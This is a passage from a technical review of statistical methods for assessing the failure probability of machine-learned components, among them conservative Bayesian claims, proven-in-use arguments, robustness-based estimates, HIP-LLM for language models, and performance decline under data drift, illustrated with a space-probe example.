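Doubt about independence can raise the limit on $p$ much more when the assessor wants high confidence. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a program passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who is sure the tests are independent can be 99% confident that $p$ is below $4.7\times10^{-5}$. With a 0.35% doubt about independence, the limit rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

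The decline does not happen if the program might contain no faults, because a perfect program would also pass every test. Salako and Zhao think simple reactor protection software could be fault-free, but they don't expect this of self-driving cars, which rely on imperfect machine learning. A few scattered failures can also help, because a failure followed by successes rules out the most pessimistic explanation, that every test repeats the outcome of the first. Confidence can then eventually approach certainty, although the failures make the test much longer.

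### After a failure and a repair

When a test fails, engineers normally repair the fault and start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad follow Littlewood and Wright's more cautious proposal to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing.

In their example, they calculate how many test demands would justify about 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will all succeed. They compare a uniform prior, which treats all values of $p$ as equally plausible, with the worst prior that gives the same probabilities to just three ranges of $p$.

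| Failures in the test | Total demands, uniform prior | Total demands, worst compatible prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

With the uniform prior, a failure on the 4,000th demand requires 5,229 further demands if the engineers keep the record and 4,602 if they restart the count. The worst compatible prior requires five to ten times as many demands in total, which indicates how much the uniform prior's lower total depends on the unexamined parts of its curve.

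Under some priors, including the one used for the probe, confidence can never recover after a failure. The probe's prior specifies only 90% confidence that $p$ is at most $10^{-9}$. In the worst case, all of that 90% lies at $p=0$, and a single failure rules it out because a perfect component cannot fail. The worst-case confidence then drops to zero and stays there. To avoid this, the engineers would have to set a lower limit on $p$. If they are certain that $p$ is at least $10^{-10}$, they can regain 95% confidence after 310 million decisions, or 118 missions. The direct test needed 93 missions after one failure, so a strong prior that saves most of the testing when nothing goes wrong can require more testing after a single failure.

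Assuming that a repair changed nothing is cautious only if the repair did not make the system worse, and retraining comes with no such guarantee. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that engineers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining.

### Carrying evidence into a new environment

A component's surroundings can change even when the component is frozen. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven through a winter without failing and now faces summer in the same city. Engineers often either count the winter record in full or discard it. The paper's framework counts part of it, depending on how confident they are that summer is no worse than winter.

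Let $X_A$ be the failure probability per driving scenario in winter and $X_B$ the one in summer. The assessor states three beliefs:

- with confidence $\theta$, $X_A$ is at most a small value $\varepsilon$;
- with the same confidence $\theta$, $X_B$ is at most $\varepsilon$;
- with confidence $\phi$, $X_B$ is no larger than $X_A$.

After $n_A$ failure-free scenarios in winter and $n_B$ in summer, the method weights each pair of values $(X_A, X_B)$ by $(1-X_A)^{n_A}(1-X_B)^{n_B}$ and again looks for the prior that gives the least confidence in the summer target. The winter evidence counts indirectly, not as a fixed number of summer scenarios. It makes a high $X_A$ unlikely, and if summer is no worse than winter, a high $X_B$ becomes unlikely too.

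In the numerical example, $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-4}$, the target is $10^{-3}$, $\theta$ is 0.8 and $\phi$ is 0.9. The value of $\phi$ is a judgement, based on adverse conditions making up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that, with 200 clean summer scenarios, confidence rises from 0.844 without winter evidence to about 0.899 with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. They estimate that these winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

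These confidence figures look too high for a worst case. One prior that satisfies all three beliefs puts 70% probability on a car exactly at $\varepsilon$ in both seasons and 10% on a car just over the target in both. It puts another 10% on a car that is perfect in winter but just over the target in summer, and the last 10% on one that always fails in winter but is at $\varepsilon$ in summer. This prior gives confidences of only 0.827 and 0.847. The general finding still holds, since by this calculation the 1,000 winter scenarios are equivalent to only about 160 summer ones.

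The same logic applies to a probe, with ground tests in place of winter and space in place of summer. Suppose the engineers have no flight data and are 90% confident, for each environment, that $p$ is at most $10^{-9}$. If they are 99% confident that space is no worse than the ground tests, about 49 million clean decisions on the ground give 95% confidence in the target for space. If they are only 95% confident that space is no worse, their confidence in the target never gets above about 93%, however many ground tests they run, and if they are 90% confident, it never gets above 89%. These limits exist because ground tests cannot rule out a component that works on the ground and fails in space.

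Engineers can sometimes justify a high $\phi$ by making the ground tests harsher than the mission. If they expect dust on the lens in 1% of the pictures, they can test with dust in 5%. This works only if the component passes the harsher test without a failure and dust is the only important difference between the test and the mission.

The engineers have nothing to compare for conditions that the ground tests did not include. Counting adverse conditions does not help either, because a network may fail on a scene that looks easy to a person but differs from its training images. The framework also assumes that the system does not change, so it does not cover a network whose parameters radiation has altered.

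The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows how the comparison can fail. Its inertial reference system included software from Ariane 4, which engineers had tested less because it had worked before. Ariane 5 accelerated sideways more strongly than Ariane 4, which pushed a value out of the range the software could handle and crashed both the main and the backup computer. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, assume for their analysis that the component worked without error in all 116 Ariane 4 missions. Even then, the new flight path would have invalidated the proven-in-use argument.

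### "Proven in use" and its critics

The Ariane engineers relied on an informal version of a proven-in-use argument, which treats a component as reliable because it has a long record of working elsewhere. Safety standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, allow these arguments under certain conditions. Morikawa and Matsubara include them among five possible ways to get learned components accepted. Such arguments are attractive because they don't require understanding how the network works.

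Schäbe and Braband defend a fairly permissive approach to using evidence from other environments. They show that if a program has many independent faults and random inputs rarely trigger any one of them, it fails at an approximately constant average rate, and the standard formulas apply. The approach requires environments that are similar and typical of the intended use, and a record of every failure and all operating time. A component with a bug fix usually counts as a different component.

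Many operating records are also too short. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband estimate that it had completed about 50,000 treatments without trouble before the first accident, and they count these as operating hours. The lowest safety level in IEC 61508 would have required 300,000 hours.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, are much stricter. They insist that the distribution of inputs in the new use must be identical to the old one, not just similar. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode. The service record doesn't contain this combination, because nobody regards maintenance as normal use. If the new application occasionally produces it, the software fails, even though the two sets of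 inputs otherwise match.

Taken literally, the requirement that a mission's inputs be identical to earlier ones would rule out nearly every proven-in-use argument, because no mission can show this. A weaker condition is enough in principle. If the old and new distributions differ in at most a share $\delta$ of their probability, the failure probability can rise by at most $\delta$. For the probe, however, $\delta$ would have to be well below $1.95\times10^{-8}$, because one new input in 51 million that the network always gets wrong would use up the entire allowed failure probability. At this level the strict requirement is close to right, unless the engineers have separate reasons to think that the network handles the new inputs well.

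Ladkin and Littlewood also require that every failure be detected, which is difficult for a learned component. A satellite that deletes cloudy pictures before transmission, as Φsat-1 did, never sends the pictures it deleted by mistake, so its record will look better than its actual performance. Hidden dependencies are another problem. In one case Ladkin and Littlewood describe, developers assured the assessors that their software did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

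A component can also build up a record during its own service. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this for airliners. An aircraft type might make only a thousand test flights before certification, far too few to support a claim about the as many as 100 million to a billion flights it may make over its life. But the test flights can help support a claim about the first six months of service with a small fleet, and the flights in those months then support a claim about the next period with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar scheme for self-driving cars, which ties each stage of deployment to a conservative prediction for a limited time ahead.

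A single probe gains little from this. Reliability of 95% over the first month alone allows a failure probability of about $1.2\times10^{-6}$ per decision, sixty times the limit for the whole mission. But the engineers have to be able to withdraw the component's authority if the early record is bad, and they can't do that if a fatal mistake has already ended the mission. The record also grows too slowly. If the engineers start with 90% confidence that $p$ is at most $10^{-9}$, a flawless five-year flight would raise their worst-case confidence in the target to only 90.4%.

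## Estimating misclassification rates from expected inputs and robustness tests

Dong and colleagues propose using robustness tests, which check whether small changes to an input change the network's output, to provide the prior belief that Bayesian methods need. Their model combines these tests with an estimate of the operational profile.

Robustness alone is weak evidence of reliability. A network that labels every picture "dog" is perfectly robust but wrong about every picture of anything else. Dong and colleagues therefore count an answer as correct only if it matches the true label, so they also need true labels for the altered pictures. For these, they rely on Yang and colleagues' observation that in common image datasets, pictures with different labels lie at least a distance $2r$ apart, where $r$ is three to seven times the size of the changes that robustness studies usually make.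 A slightly altered picture of a rock is therefore still a picture of a rock, and one human label covers all its close neighbours. This could save much of the labelling that makes a direct test of 154 million pictures expensive.

### From cells to a failure probability

The model has four steps:

1. *Divide the input space into cells.* Each cell is narrower than $r$, so all inputs in it should have the same true label.
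2. *Estimate how often operation visits each cell.* Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump $K$ of width $h$ on each of the $n$ collected inputs $X_j$ and adds the bumps together. In $d$ dimensions the estimated density is
$$\widehat{\mathrm{Op}}(x)=\frac{1}{nh^d}\sum_{j=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{x-X_j}{h}\right).$$
Multiplying the density at the cell's centre by the cell's volume gives $\mathrm{Op}_i$, the chance that the next input falls in cell $i$.
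3. *Estimate how often the network is wrong in each cell.* The assessor draws random inputs from the cell and counts the share that the network mislabels. This share is the estimate of $p_i$.
4. *Add up the cells.* The failure probability per decision is
$$p=\sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,p_i.$$

Dong and colleagues write $\lambda$ for $p$. The sum is the integral that defines $p$, cut into small pieces.

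The third step requires a true label for every cell. If all the labelled data in a cell share one label, the cell takes that label. If the data have two different labels, a border between classes runs through the cell, and the model pessimistically sets $p_i$ to 1. Many cells contain no data, so the network labels a random sample of inputs from each of these cells, and the model uses the most frequent label as the true one.

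Both factors in the sum are estimates with a variance. For $\mathrm{Op}_i$, the assessor refits the density many times to resampled data and measures how much the results differ. For $p_i$, the variance follows from the sample of random inputs. If all these estimates are independent of one another,

$$\mathrm{E}[p]=\sum_i \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Op}_i]\,\mathrm{E}[p_i],$$

$$\mathrm{Var}[p]=\sum_i\Big(\mathrm{E}[p_i]^2\,\mathrm{Var}[\mathrm{Op}_i]+\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Op}_i]^2\,\mathrm{Var}[p_i]+\mathrm{Var}[\mathrm{Op}_i]\,\mathrm{Var}[p_i]\Big).$$

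Treating $p$ as normally distributed gives an upper bound of $\mathrm{E}[p]+z\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[p]}$, where $z$ is 1.96 for 97.5% confidence.

### A two-dimensional example

Dong and colleagues first apply the model to a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network has to classify points in a square with sides of length 1. They estimate $r$ at 0.004013 from the smallest distance between points with different labels. They make the cells 0.004 wide, which gives a 250 by 250 grid (62,500 cells). The network mislabels 1.80% of the test points, while the model's estimate of $p$ is 0.004891, with an upper bound of 0.004899.

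Weighting the cells by the operational profile $\mathrm{Op}_i$ raises the estimated error 64% above the plain average over all cells, which is 0.002982. The network makes most of its mistakes near the border between the classes, in the middle of the square, where inputs are also most common. Other robustness scores omit this weighting. *TestifAI* (2026), for example, averages a network's scores over a set of tests, such as rotated images, regardless of how often each change occurs in operation.

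The upper bound is less than 0.2% above the estimate because the model assumes that errors in different cells are independent, so they would mostly cancel out. An estimate of 0.0049 is equivalent to failing everywhere in about 300 equally weighted cells, and the relative error of a sum of 300 independent terms is about 17 times smaller than that of a single term. But errors in neighbouring cells are closely related, because the bumps in the density estimate have a width of 0.2, or 50 cells. Even if all the errors were perfectly correlated, the bound would rise only to about 0.0050.

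The published figures are also inconsistent. Dong and colleagues give the variance as 0.000004, which would put the bound at 0.0088. Their bound of 0.004899 follows only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. The figures for their two other two-dimensional datasets have the same inconsistency.

A larger problem is that the bound covers estimation errors but not false assumptions. The model assumes that its data come from the operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, which presents the first version of the model, that if the test points also come from this profile, the ordinary test error is another estimate of $p$. An error of 1.80% would mean 18 mistakes in a test set of 1,000 points. A network with a $p$ of 0.0049 would make about five, and would make 18 or more only about four times in a million.

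| Dataset | Test error | Estimated $p$ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Synthetic, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Synthetic, dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the robustness of these networks, and the better agreement in the last row to the richer data. Empty cells could also explain the pattern. If the network is wrong everywhere in an empty cell, its wrong answer wins the vote and is treated as correct, so the model records no mistakes there. Sparse data leave more cells empty, so more of these mistakes go uncounted.

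### Changes for images

The space of possible images has far too many cells to test. The handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset have 28 by 28 pixels, and just cutting each pixel's range in half would produce about $10^{236}$ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate the operational profile in a compressed space. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that reduces a picture to a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. They use 8 numbers for each digit and 16 for each picture in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They then apply kernel density estimation to these numbers instead of the pixels.

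In place of a cell, the model uses a neighbourhood, which consists of a rebuilt picture and all the pictures that differ from it by no more than a set amount in any pixel. The assessor tests a random sample of $k$ neighbourhoods and calculates

$$\mathrm{E}[p]=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\mathrm{E}[p_i]}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the estimated density at the picture in the middle. The upper bound now reflects only the choice of sample, on the assumption that errors in $w_i$ and $p_i$ are negligible by comparison.

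Mistakes within a neighbourhood can be extremely rare, and dividing the input space does not by itself make them easier to find. If the probe's inputs were points spread evenly over the 62,500 cells of the square, showing a $p$ of $1.95\times10^{-8}$ by random sampling would still take 154 million failure-free samples, or about 2,460 per cell. For images, Dong and colleagues use adaptive multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues had adapted to neural networks. The method starts with random inputs and keeps the 10% that bring the network closest to a mistake. It then samples more inputs near those, keeps the closest 10% again, and repeats this until it reaches actual mistakes. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the probability of a mistake. Eight stages reach a probability of $10^{-8}$ with thousands of samples rather than hundreds of millions. Around one selected digit,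 the method gave a misclassification probability of $5.85\times10^{-19}$.

| Dataset and training | Test error | Estimated $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

In adversarial training, developers train the network on images they have altered to mislead it. On CIFAR-10, this nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimated $p$ by more than two thirds. For a wheeled robot that detects traffic signs, it reduced the average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss may outweigh the gain in robustness.

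### Why the image estimates are hard to trust

Some of these estimates are much higher than the test errors, and others are much lower. On CIFAR-10, the estimate for the ordinary network is almost four times the test error, which could mean that small changes to the pixels often mislead the network. However, such changes may be rarer in operation than in the robustness test.

The difference is harder to explain on MNIST. The ordinary network misclassifies about 235 of the 10,000 test digits, whereas the estimated rate of 0.047% would mean about five. The estimate also draws on the 60,000 training digits, which the network classifies more accurately, but the error over all 70,000 is still 0.77%, about 16 times the estimate. The autoencoder may be partly responsible, because it rebuilds each digit without some of the oddities that mislead the network.

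The weights seem to introduce a further error. The model assumes that the collected pictures come from the operational profile, so common scenes already appear more often in the sample. Giving them more weight counts their frequency twice. Suppose 90% of a rover's pictures show flat ground and 10% show rocks, and both kinds occupy equal parts of the compressed space. If the network is wrong on 1% of the flat-ground pictures and 10% of the rock pictures, the true $p$ is 1.9%. The weighted formula gives 1.1%, while a plain average over the sampled pictures would give the correct 1.9%. For the ordinary MNIST network, Dong and colleagues report that the plain average is above the test error, which makes it at least about 50 times the weighted estimate.

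The result depends heavily on choices like these. In the first version of the model, Zhao and colleagues divided the compressed space into cells and tested only those where they expected inputs to fall most often during operation, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. They estimated $p$ at 3.65% for MNIST and 23.4% for CIFAR-10. The MNIST estimate was 77 times higher than in the later study, even though the two networks had the same training and test errors.

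### Assumptions on a long mission

The model needs data that represent the mission. Training sets usually don't represent it, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of examples of every class, especially when they don't know the future profile. Dong and colleagues say engineers can assemble a separate dataset, which needs no labels, from earlier applications, simulations and expert judgement. They also suggest updating the profile during operation, which would help if it changes.

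This is a reasonable answer for self-driving cars, which have millions of miles of recorded driving, but less so for a probe heading somewhere no camera has been. A dataset of a million pictures has a 98% chance of missing a scene that makes up one picture in 51 million. If that scene looked unlike the rest of the data, the density estimate would give it almost no weight, even though a scene this rare can use up the probe's whole allowance.

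The vote in empty cells is an even weaker point. For the rover trained on noon pictures, evening scenes fall into empty cells. If the network consistently labels the shadows there as rocks, the vote makes "rock" count as the true label, and the estimated error is close to zero exactly where the network fails. Dong and colleagues accept that the assumption is strong if the network does worse than random guessing in some regions, and they suggest finding ways to detect such regions or paying people to label more data. The version for images avoids the vote only by testing the neighbourhoods of collected pictures and leaving the empty regions out of the estimate.

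Within each cell or neighbourhood, the model also assumes that all inputs are equally likely. Dong and colleagues expect this to be common, because inputs so close together may differ only by random noise, but they say each safety case must justify it. Random changes to individual pixels rarely look like dust, shadows or a scratched lens, which alter many pixels together. The figure of $5.85\times10^{-19}$ therefore describes resistance to random noise around one digit, and is little guide to how the network would perform with a dirty lens. A large smear could even move the picture out of its neighbourhood.

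The assumption that the estimates are independent matters more on a mission than in the two-dimensional example, because engineers who misjudge how dusty the site is will misjudge the frequency of every dusty scene, and these errors do not cancel. Dong and colleagues say the assumption is hard to justify in practice. They adopt it mainly to keep the mathematics manageable, note that other models that divide the input space do the same, and suggest that Bayesian methods could relax it.

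They also doubt that any other reliability model for learned components is as rigorous with weaker assumptions. A direct test assumes less, since it needs neither cells nor votes, but someone has to provide the 154 million labels. The model is a poor source of the prior belief that the probe's engineers need, because its estimate can change by a factor of 50 with the choice of weights. Such an estimate cannot support 90% confidence that $p$ is at most $10^{-9}$. The model may still help the engineers compare two versions of a network, or find common scenes that deserve more testing because small changes to them often cause mistakes.

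### The extension to language models

A language model handles such varied tasks that dividing its inputs into small cells is impractical. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, keep the weighted sum but replace the cells with broad kinds of task, and they do not use robustness tests. Their method, HIP-LLM, groups tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as basic Python. If $\theta_{ij}$ is the chance of success in subdomain $j$ of domain $i$, the overall chance of success is

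$$s=\sum_i W_i\sum_j \Omega_{ij}\,\theta_{ij},$$

where $W_i$ is the share of tasks in each domain and $\Omega_{ij}$ is the share of each subdomain within it. The chance of completing $n$ independent tasks without a failure is $s^n$, averaged over the remaining uncertainty about $s$.

Each domain has its own prior, which all its subdomains share. Good results in one kind of coding therefore raise the estimate for another, particularly if the second has few results. Because assessors rarely know exactly which prior to use, the method calculates the result for a range of priors and reports the lower and upper limits.

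Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the method to four models, using two coding and two reading benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on one reading benchmark, BoolQ, but only 55.2% on the other, RACE-H. By the weighted sum, it would fail on about 13% of reading tasks if nine in ten resembled BoolQ, and on about 41% if nine in ten resembled RACE-H. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H, the same change would raise the failure rate only from about 11% to 15%.

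The main experiment sets each task type's share by benchmark size, so 15% of the tasks are coding and 85% are reading. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say these shares are only for demonstration. Records of real use would be better, but *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* warns that they can contain few examples of important tasks and that user feedback may be selective.

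Using shares based on the benchmark sizes, the paper estimates that the expected chance of success on the next task is between 80% and 87% for all four models. GPT-4o's scores give about 68%, so the figures for that model are inconsistent. Even at 87%, the chance of completing ten independent tasks in a row is about 25%.

HIP-LLM assumes that every task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones, so it does not apply to agents whose earlier actions affect later tasks.

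### Checking the estimates against failures

Both lines of work include checks against a known or independently calculated answer. Dong and colleagues apply their model to CORONET, a decision-support tool that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer. Their result agrees with a direct estimate from 100,000 random samples, which supports the calculation but does not show that those samples resemble future patients.

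Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues test HIP-LLM on a simulated system whose true chance of success is 58.6%. They generate 100 to 1,000 results per subdomain and set each subdomain's share by its amount of data, but these shares do not match the true profile. Three simpler Bayesian methods give central estimates of 57.3% to 57.5%, and HIP-LLM gives a range of 57.1% to 57.5%. HIP-LLM is thus no more accurate here, but its range shows how much the estimate depends on the prior. Using the true shares reduces the error.

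Neither check compares a pre-deployment estimate with failures later observed in service. Such a comparison would be feasible for a network with a $p$ of 0.047%, which should misclassify about 47 of 100,000 labelled pictures from operation. Ideally, the record would also include the type of each mistake. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* has to use a separate calculation for assessors who know how many failures occurred but not which were false alarms.

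A probe that just meets its target would average only 0.05 wrong decisions in five years, so even a complete flight record could hardly confirm the estimate. Its engineers would have to check the method on much less reliable networks and assume it remains accurate for failure probabilities thousands of times lower.

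## How failure rates change as conditions drift

Even a perfect estimate of $p$ before launch holds only for the operational profile it was based on. The probe's inputs will change over five years, which will change the failure rate of its frozen network.

### How far a shift can raise the failure probability

Let $E$ be the set of inputs that the network gets wrong. For a frozen network $E$ is fixed, so the failure probability is $P(E)$ under the old profile $P$ and $Q(E)$ under the new profile $Q$. The total variation distance between the profiles is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs:

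$$d(P,Q)=\sup_A |Q(A)-P(A)|.$$

$E$ is one of the sets $A$ in this comparison, so

$$|Q(E)-P(E)|\le d(P,Q).$$

The failure probability can therefore change by at most the distance between the profiles. If the correct answer to an input can also change, the same argument applies to pairs of inputs and correct answers.

This bound is useless for tiny failure probabilities. Suppose engineers claim a $p$ of $10^{-8}$ and the profile then shifts by 0.001. The new $p$ could be as high as 0.00100001, about 100,000 times the claimed value, and the probe's expected number of wrong decisions could rise from 0.026 to 2,630. Measuring the shift more precisely would not help much. Engineers would need 154 million pictures from the new conditions to rule out, with 95% confidence, a new kind of scene that makes up one picture in 51 million, but the whole flight supplies only 2.63 million.

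The real increase is usually far below the bound, because a network gets many unfamiliar inputs right. In the earlier example, dust on 1% of the pictures moves the profile by 0.01 but raises $p$ only to about $10^{-5}$. If a share $w$ of the old inputs gives way to a new kind, on which the network fails with probability $p_{\text{new}}$, then

$$Q(E)=(1-w)\,P(E)+w\,p_{\text{new}}.$$

Engineers can use this formula only if they foresaw the new kind of input and measured $p_{\text{new}}$.

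A bound on ratios suits small probabilities better. If no set of inputs becomes more than $c$ times as common as before, then $Q(E)\le c\,P(E)$, so $p$ can at most double in a season that no more than doubles the frequency of any scene. But no finite $c$ works once the mission brings a scene that the old profile did not contain.

### A failure rate that doubles every year

Consider a failure rate of 0.01 a year, which is close to the probe's limit. If it stays constant, five-year reliability is $e^{-0.05}$, or 95.1%. If it starts at 0.01 and doubles every year, it is $h(t)=0.01\cdot 2^t$ after $t$ years, and

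$$R(5)=\exp\left(-\int_0^5 0.01\cdot 2^t\,dt\right)=\exp\left(-0.01\cdot\frac{2^5-1}{\ln 2}\right)=63.9\%.$$

| Years since launch | Chance of survival, constant rate | Chance of survival, doubling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| 3 | 97.0% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 96.1% | 80.5% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 63.9% |

After one year, a constant failure rate is almost indistinguishable from a doubling one. A probe is only 1.004 times as likely to survive the year under the constant rate as under the doubling rate. Engineers would need about 6,700 probes to tell the two rates apart from first-year losses, with a 5% risk of error either way. With losses from all five years they would need only 16, but they wouldn't have that data until the mission was over.

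Engineers who expect the failure rate to double every year can keep 95% reliability by requiring an initial rate about nine times lower. This lengthens the direct test from 154 million failure-free decisions to about 1.4 billion, which the simulator can still run in 16 days at 1,000 decisions a second. The doubling time is harder to justify, and it matters because a rate that doubled every six months would need a far larger margin.

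Engineers can detect a trend much sooner from recoverable mistakes than from lost probes. If only one mistake in a thousand is fatal, a failure rate of 0.01 a year means ten mistakes a year. In the second year, there would be about ten mistakes under the constant rate and 29 under the doubling one. But the engineers would have to recognise the mistakes, which normally requires someone to know the right answers.

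### What changes during a mission

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, use three standard terms for such changes, all of which could apply to a rover:

- *Covariate shift* changes the mix of inputs but not the correct answer to each one. The rover might drive onto new terrain, or the winter sun might lengthen the shadows.
- *Label shift* changes the mix of correct answers. A boulder field contains more rocks than a plain.
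- *Concept drift* changes the correct answer to the same input. As the rover's wheels wear thin, a sharp stone it could once drive over becomes an obstacle. A change of task has the same effect, for example if scientists start asking for rocks worth sampling instead of rocks to avoid.

These changes often occur together. An ageing camera makes pictures darker or noisier, which is a covariate shift at first. Once they degrade so much that a rock and a shadow produce the same picture, the picture no longer determines the answer, so no network can get both cases right.

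The causes also differ in how well engineers can prepare for them. Engineers can age a lens in the laboratory. Seasons repeat, so training data from a full cycle should cover them. New terrain and new tasks can raise the failure rate suddenly, but the mission team has some control over when they occur. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) reports that language-model agents can also degrade as the contents of their memory change, even when their parameters are frozen.

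### Studies of model ageing

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on a year of data, then compared its error at a random later date with its error just after training. They used only models that started out reasonably accurate and datasets without abrupt changes. Even so, quality declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset.

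Accuracy often declined gradually, but some errors rose suddenly after staying low for a long time. One neural network predicted accurately for a year before its error climbed steeply, while a linear model stayed accurate on the same data. In other cases the typical error remained acceptable while the worst errors grew. A good first year is therefore weak evidence of later reliability, in practice as well as in the calculation above.

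The expected error of a frozen model cannot change unless the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers changes, so the data must have drifted in some way. Vela and colleagues are therefore only partly right to conclude that drift in the data alone does not explain the decline and that the true causes lie in the models. Their results do show that the drift can be hard to detect and that some models are much more sensitive to it than others. For example, errors on flight delays and hospital waits followed a yearly cycle, although the original data showed no visible seasonal pattern. A network trained on three months of weather data also had higher error peaks than one trained on a full year. A year on Mars lasts 687 Earth days, so a rover there would need nearly two Earth years of training data to cover every season.

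Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, built a benchmark from five datasets with dates attached. They trained models on earlier data and tested them both on held-out examples from the same years and on later ones. For four of the tasks, ordinary training gave these error rates:

| Task | Error, same period | Error, later period | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from school portraits | 2.0% | 20.5% | 10.2 |
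| Land use from satellite images | 41.9% | 45.9% | 1.1 |
| Hospital readmission | 27.0% | 38.7% | 1.4 |
| Topic of news headlines | 20.6% | 29.6% | 1.4 |

The portrait network was trained on pictures taken before 1970 and tested on pictures from the following decades, when hairstyles and clothes had changed. It had by far the lowest error at the start and the largest relative increase, as expected if a shift adds errors rather than multiplying them. By the same reasoning, the failure rate of a component with a $p$ of $10^{-8}$ could rise by a much larger factor.

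Yao and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with a substantial drop in performance, so these numbers do not measure how fast a typical model's performance declines. They report an average drop of 20%, but the scores for ordinary training on their six tasks fall by only 11.5 points on average, or about 15% of the starting values. None of the 12 alternatives they tested was consistently more robust than ordinary training.

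Later work has mostly confirmed how hard the problem is. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, asked whether developers could predict a network's future parameters from its past versions. They tried averaging old versions, shrinking the latest parameters towards zero, and extending the recent trend. None consistently beat the latest version. The best step size for the trend, chosen in hindsight, was often less than one full step and sometimes negative, which means that the parameters should have moved the other way. Madaan and colleagues argue that without assumptions about how the data change, the future can be arbitrarily different. The probe's engineers know something about how a lens darkens, so they can train on artificially darkened pictures, but they have no such model for unexplored terrain.

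Holzinger and Colletti compared types of network by training each on all data up to a given period and testing it on every other period. On the school portraits, the best convolutional networks, which classify images using small local patterns, scored about 93% in the period they had trained on and 79% on later ones. Networks already trained on large general image collections, with only a final layer trained on the portraits, started lower and lost 7.9 to 10.4 points. A small, simple network lost the least, 7.1 points, and ended at about 62%.

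Holzinger and Colletti explain that the details that best separate the classes in one period, such as features around the eyes, are often the first to lose their meaning. They advise developers to consider how long a network must run between retrainings, as well as its accuracy at launch. That is sensible advice, but the convolutional networks still made far fewer mistakes on later portraits, on average, than the steadiest network did. The pattern also did not appear in every test. Most types of network lost a similar 2.7 to 3.4 points when sorting research papers by subject. Holzinger and Colletti add that the networks differed in size as well as type, which makes the effects of each hard to separate.

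A model's score can also fall because the later cases are harder for any model. To separate this from ageing, *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a study of clinical models, compares an old model with a fresh one on the same year's patients. It uses the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The ageing effect for a model trained $\Delta$ years earlier is the average over years $t$ of

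$$\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_t-\mathrm{AUC}_{t-\Delta}}{\mathrm{AUC}_t-0.5},$$

where both models face the patients of year $t$. If the fresh model scores 0.90 and the old one 0.80, the old one has lost a quarter of the achievable skill. This also indicates what retraining would recover, which would help a mission team decide whether an upload is worth a scarce contact window. The calculation requires recent labelled data, however.

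The models in all these studies are wrong at least a few percent of the time. The results make it implausible that a failure rate would stay constant for five years without a special reason, but they include no growth rate that engineers could apply to a $p$ of $10^{-8}$.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Since a mission produces many inputs and few labels, researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from the inputs alone. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) found in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* that common measures of distance between distributions do not reliably predict accuracy. The change in a network's confidence worked better and reduced the estimation error by more than 46% on several realistic datasets.

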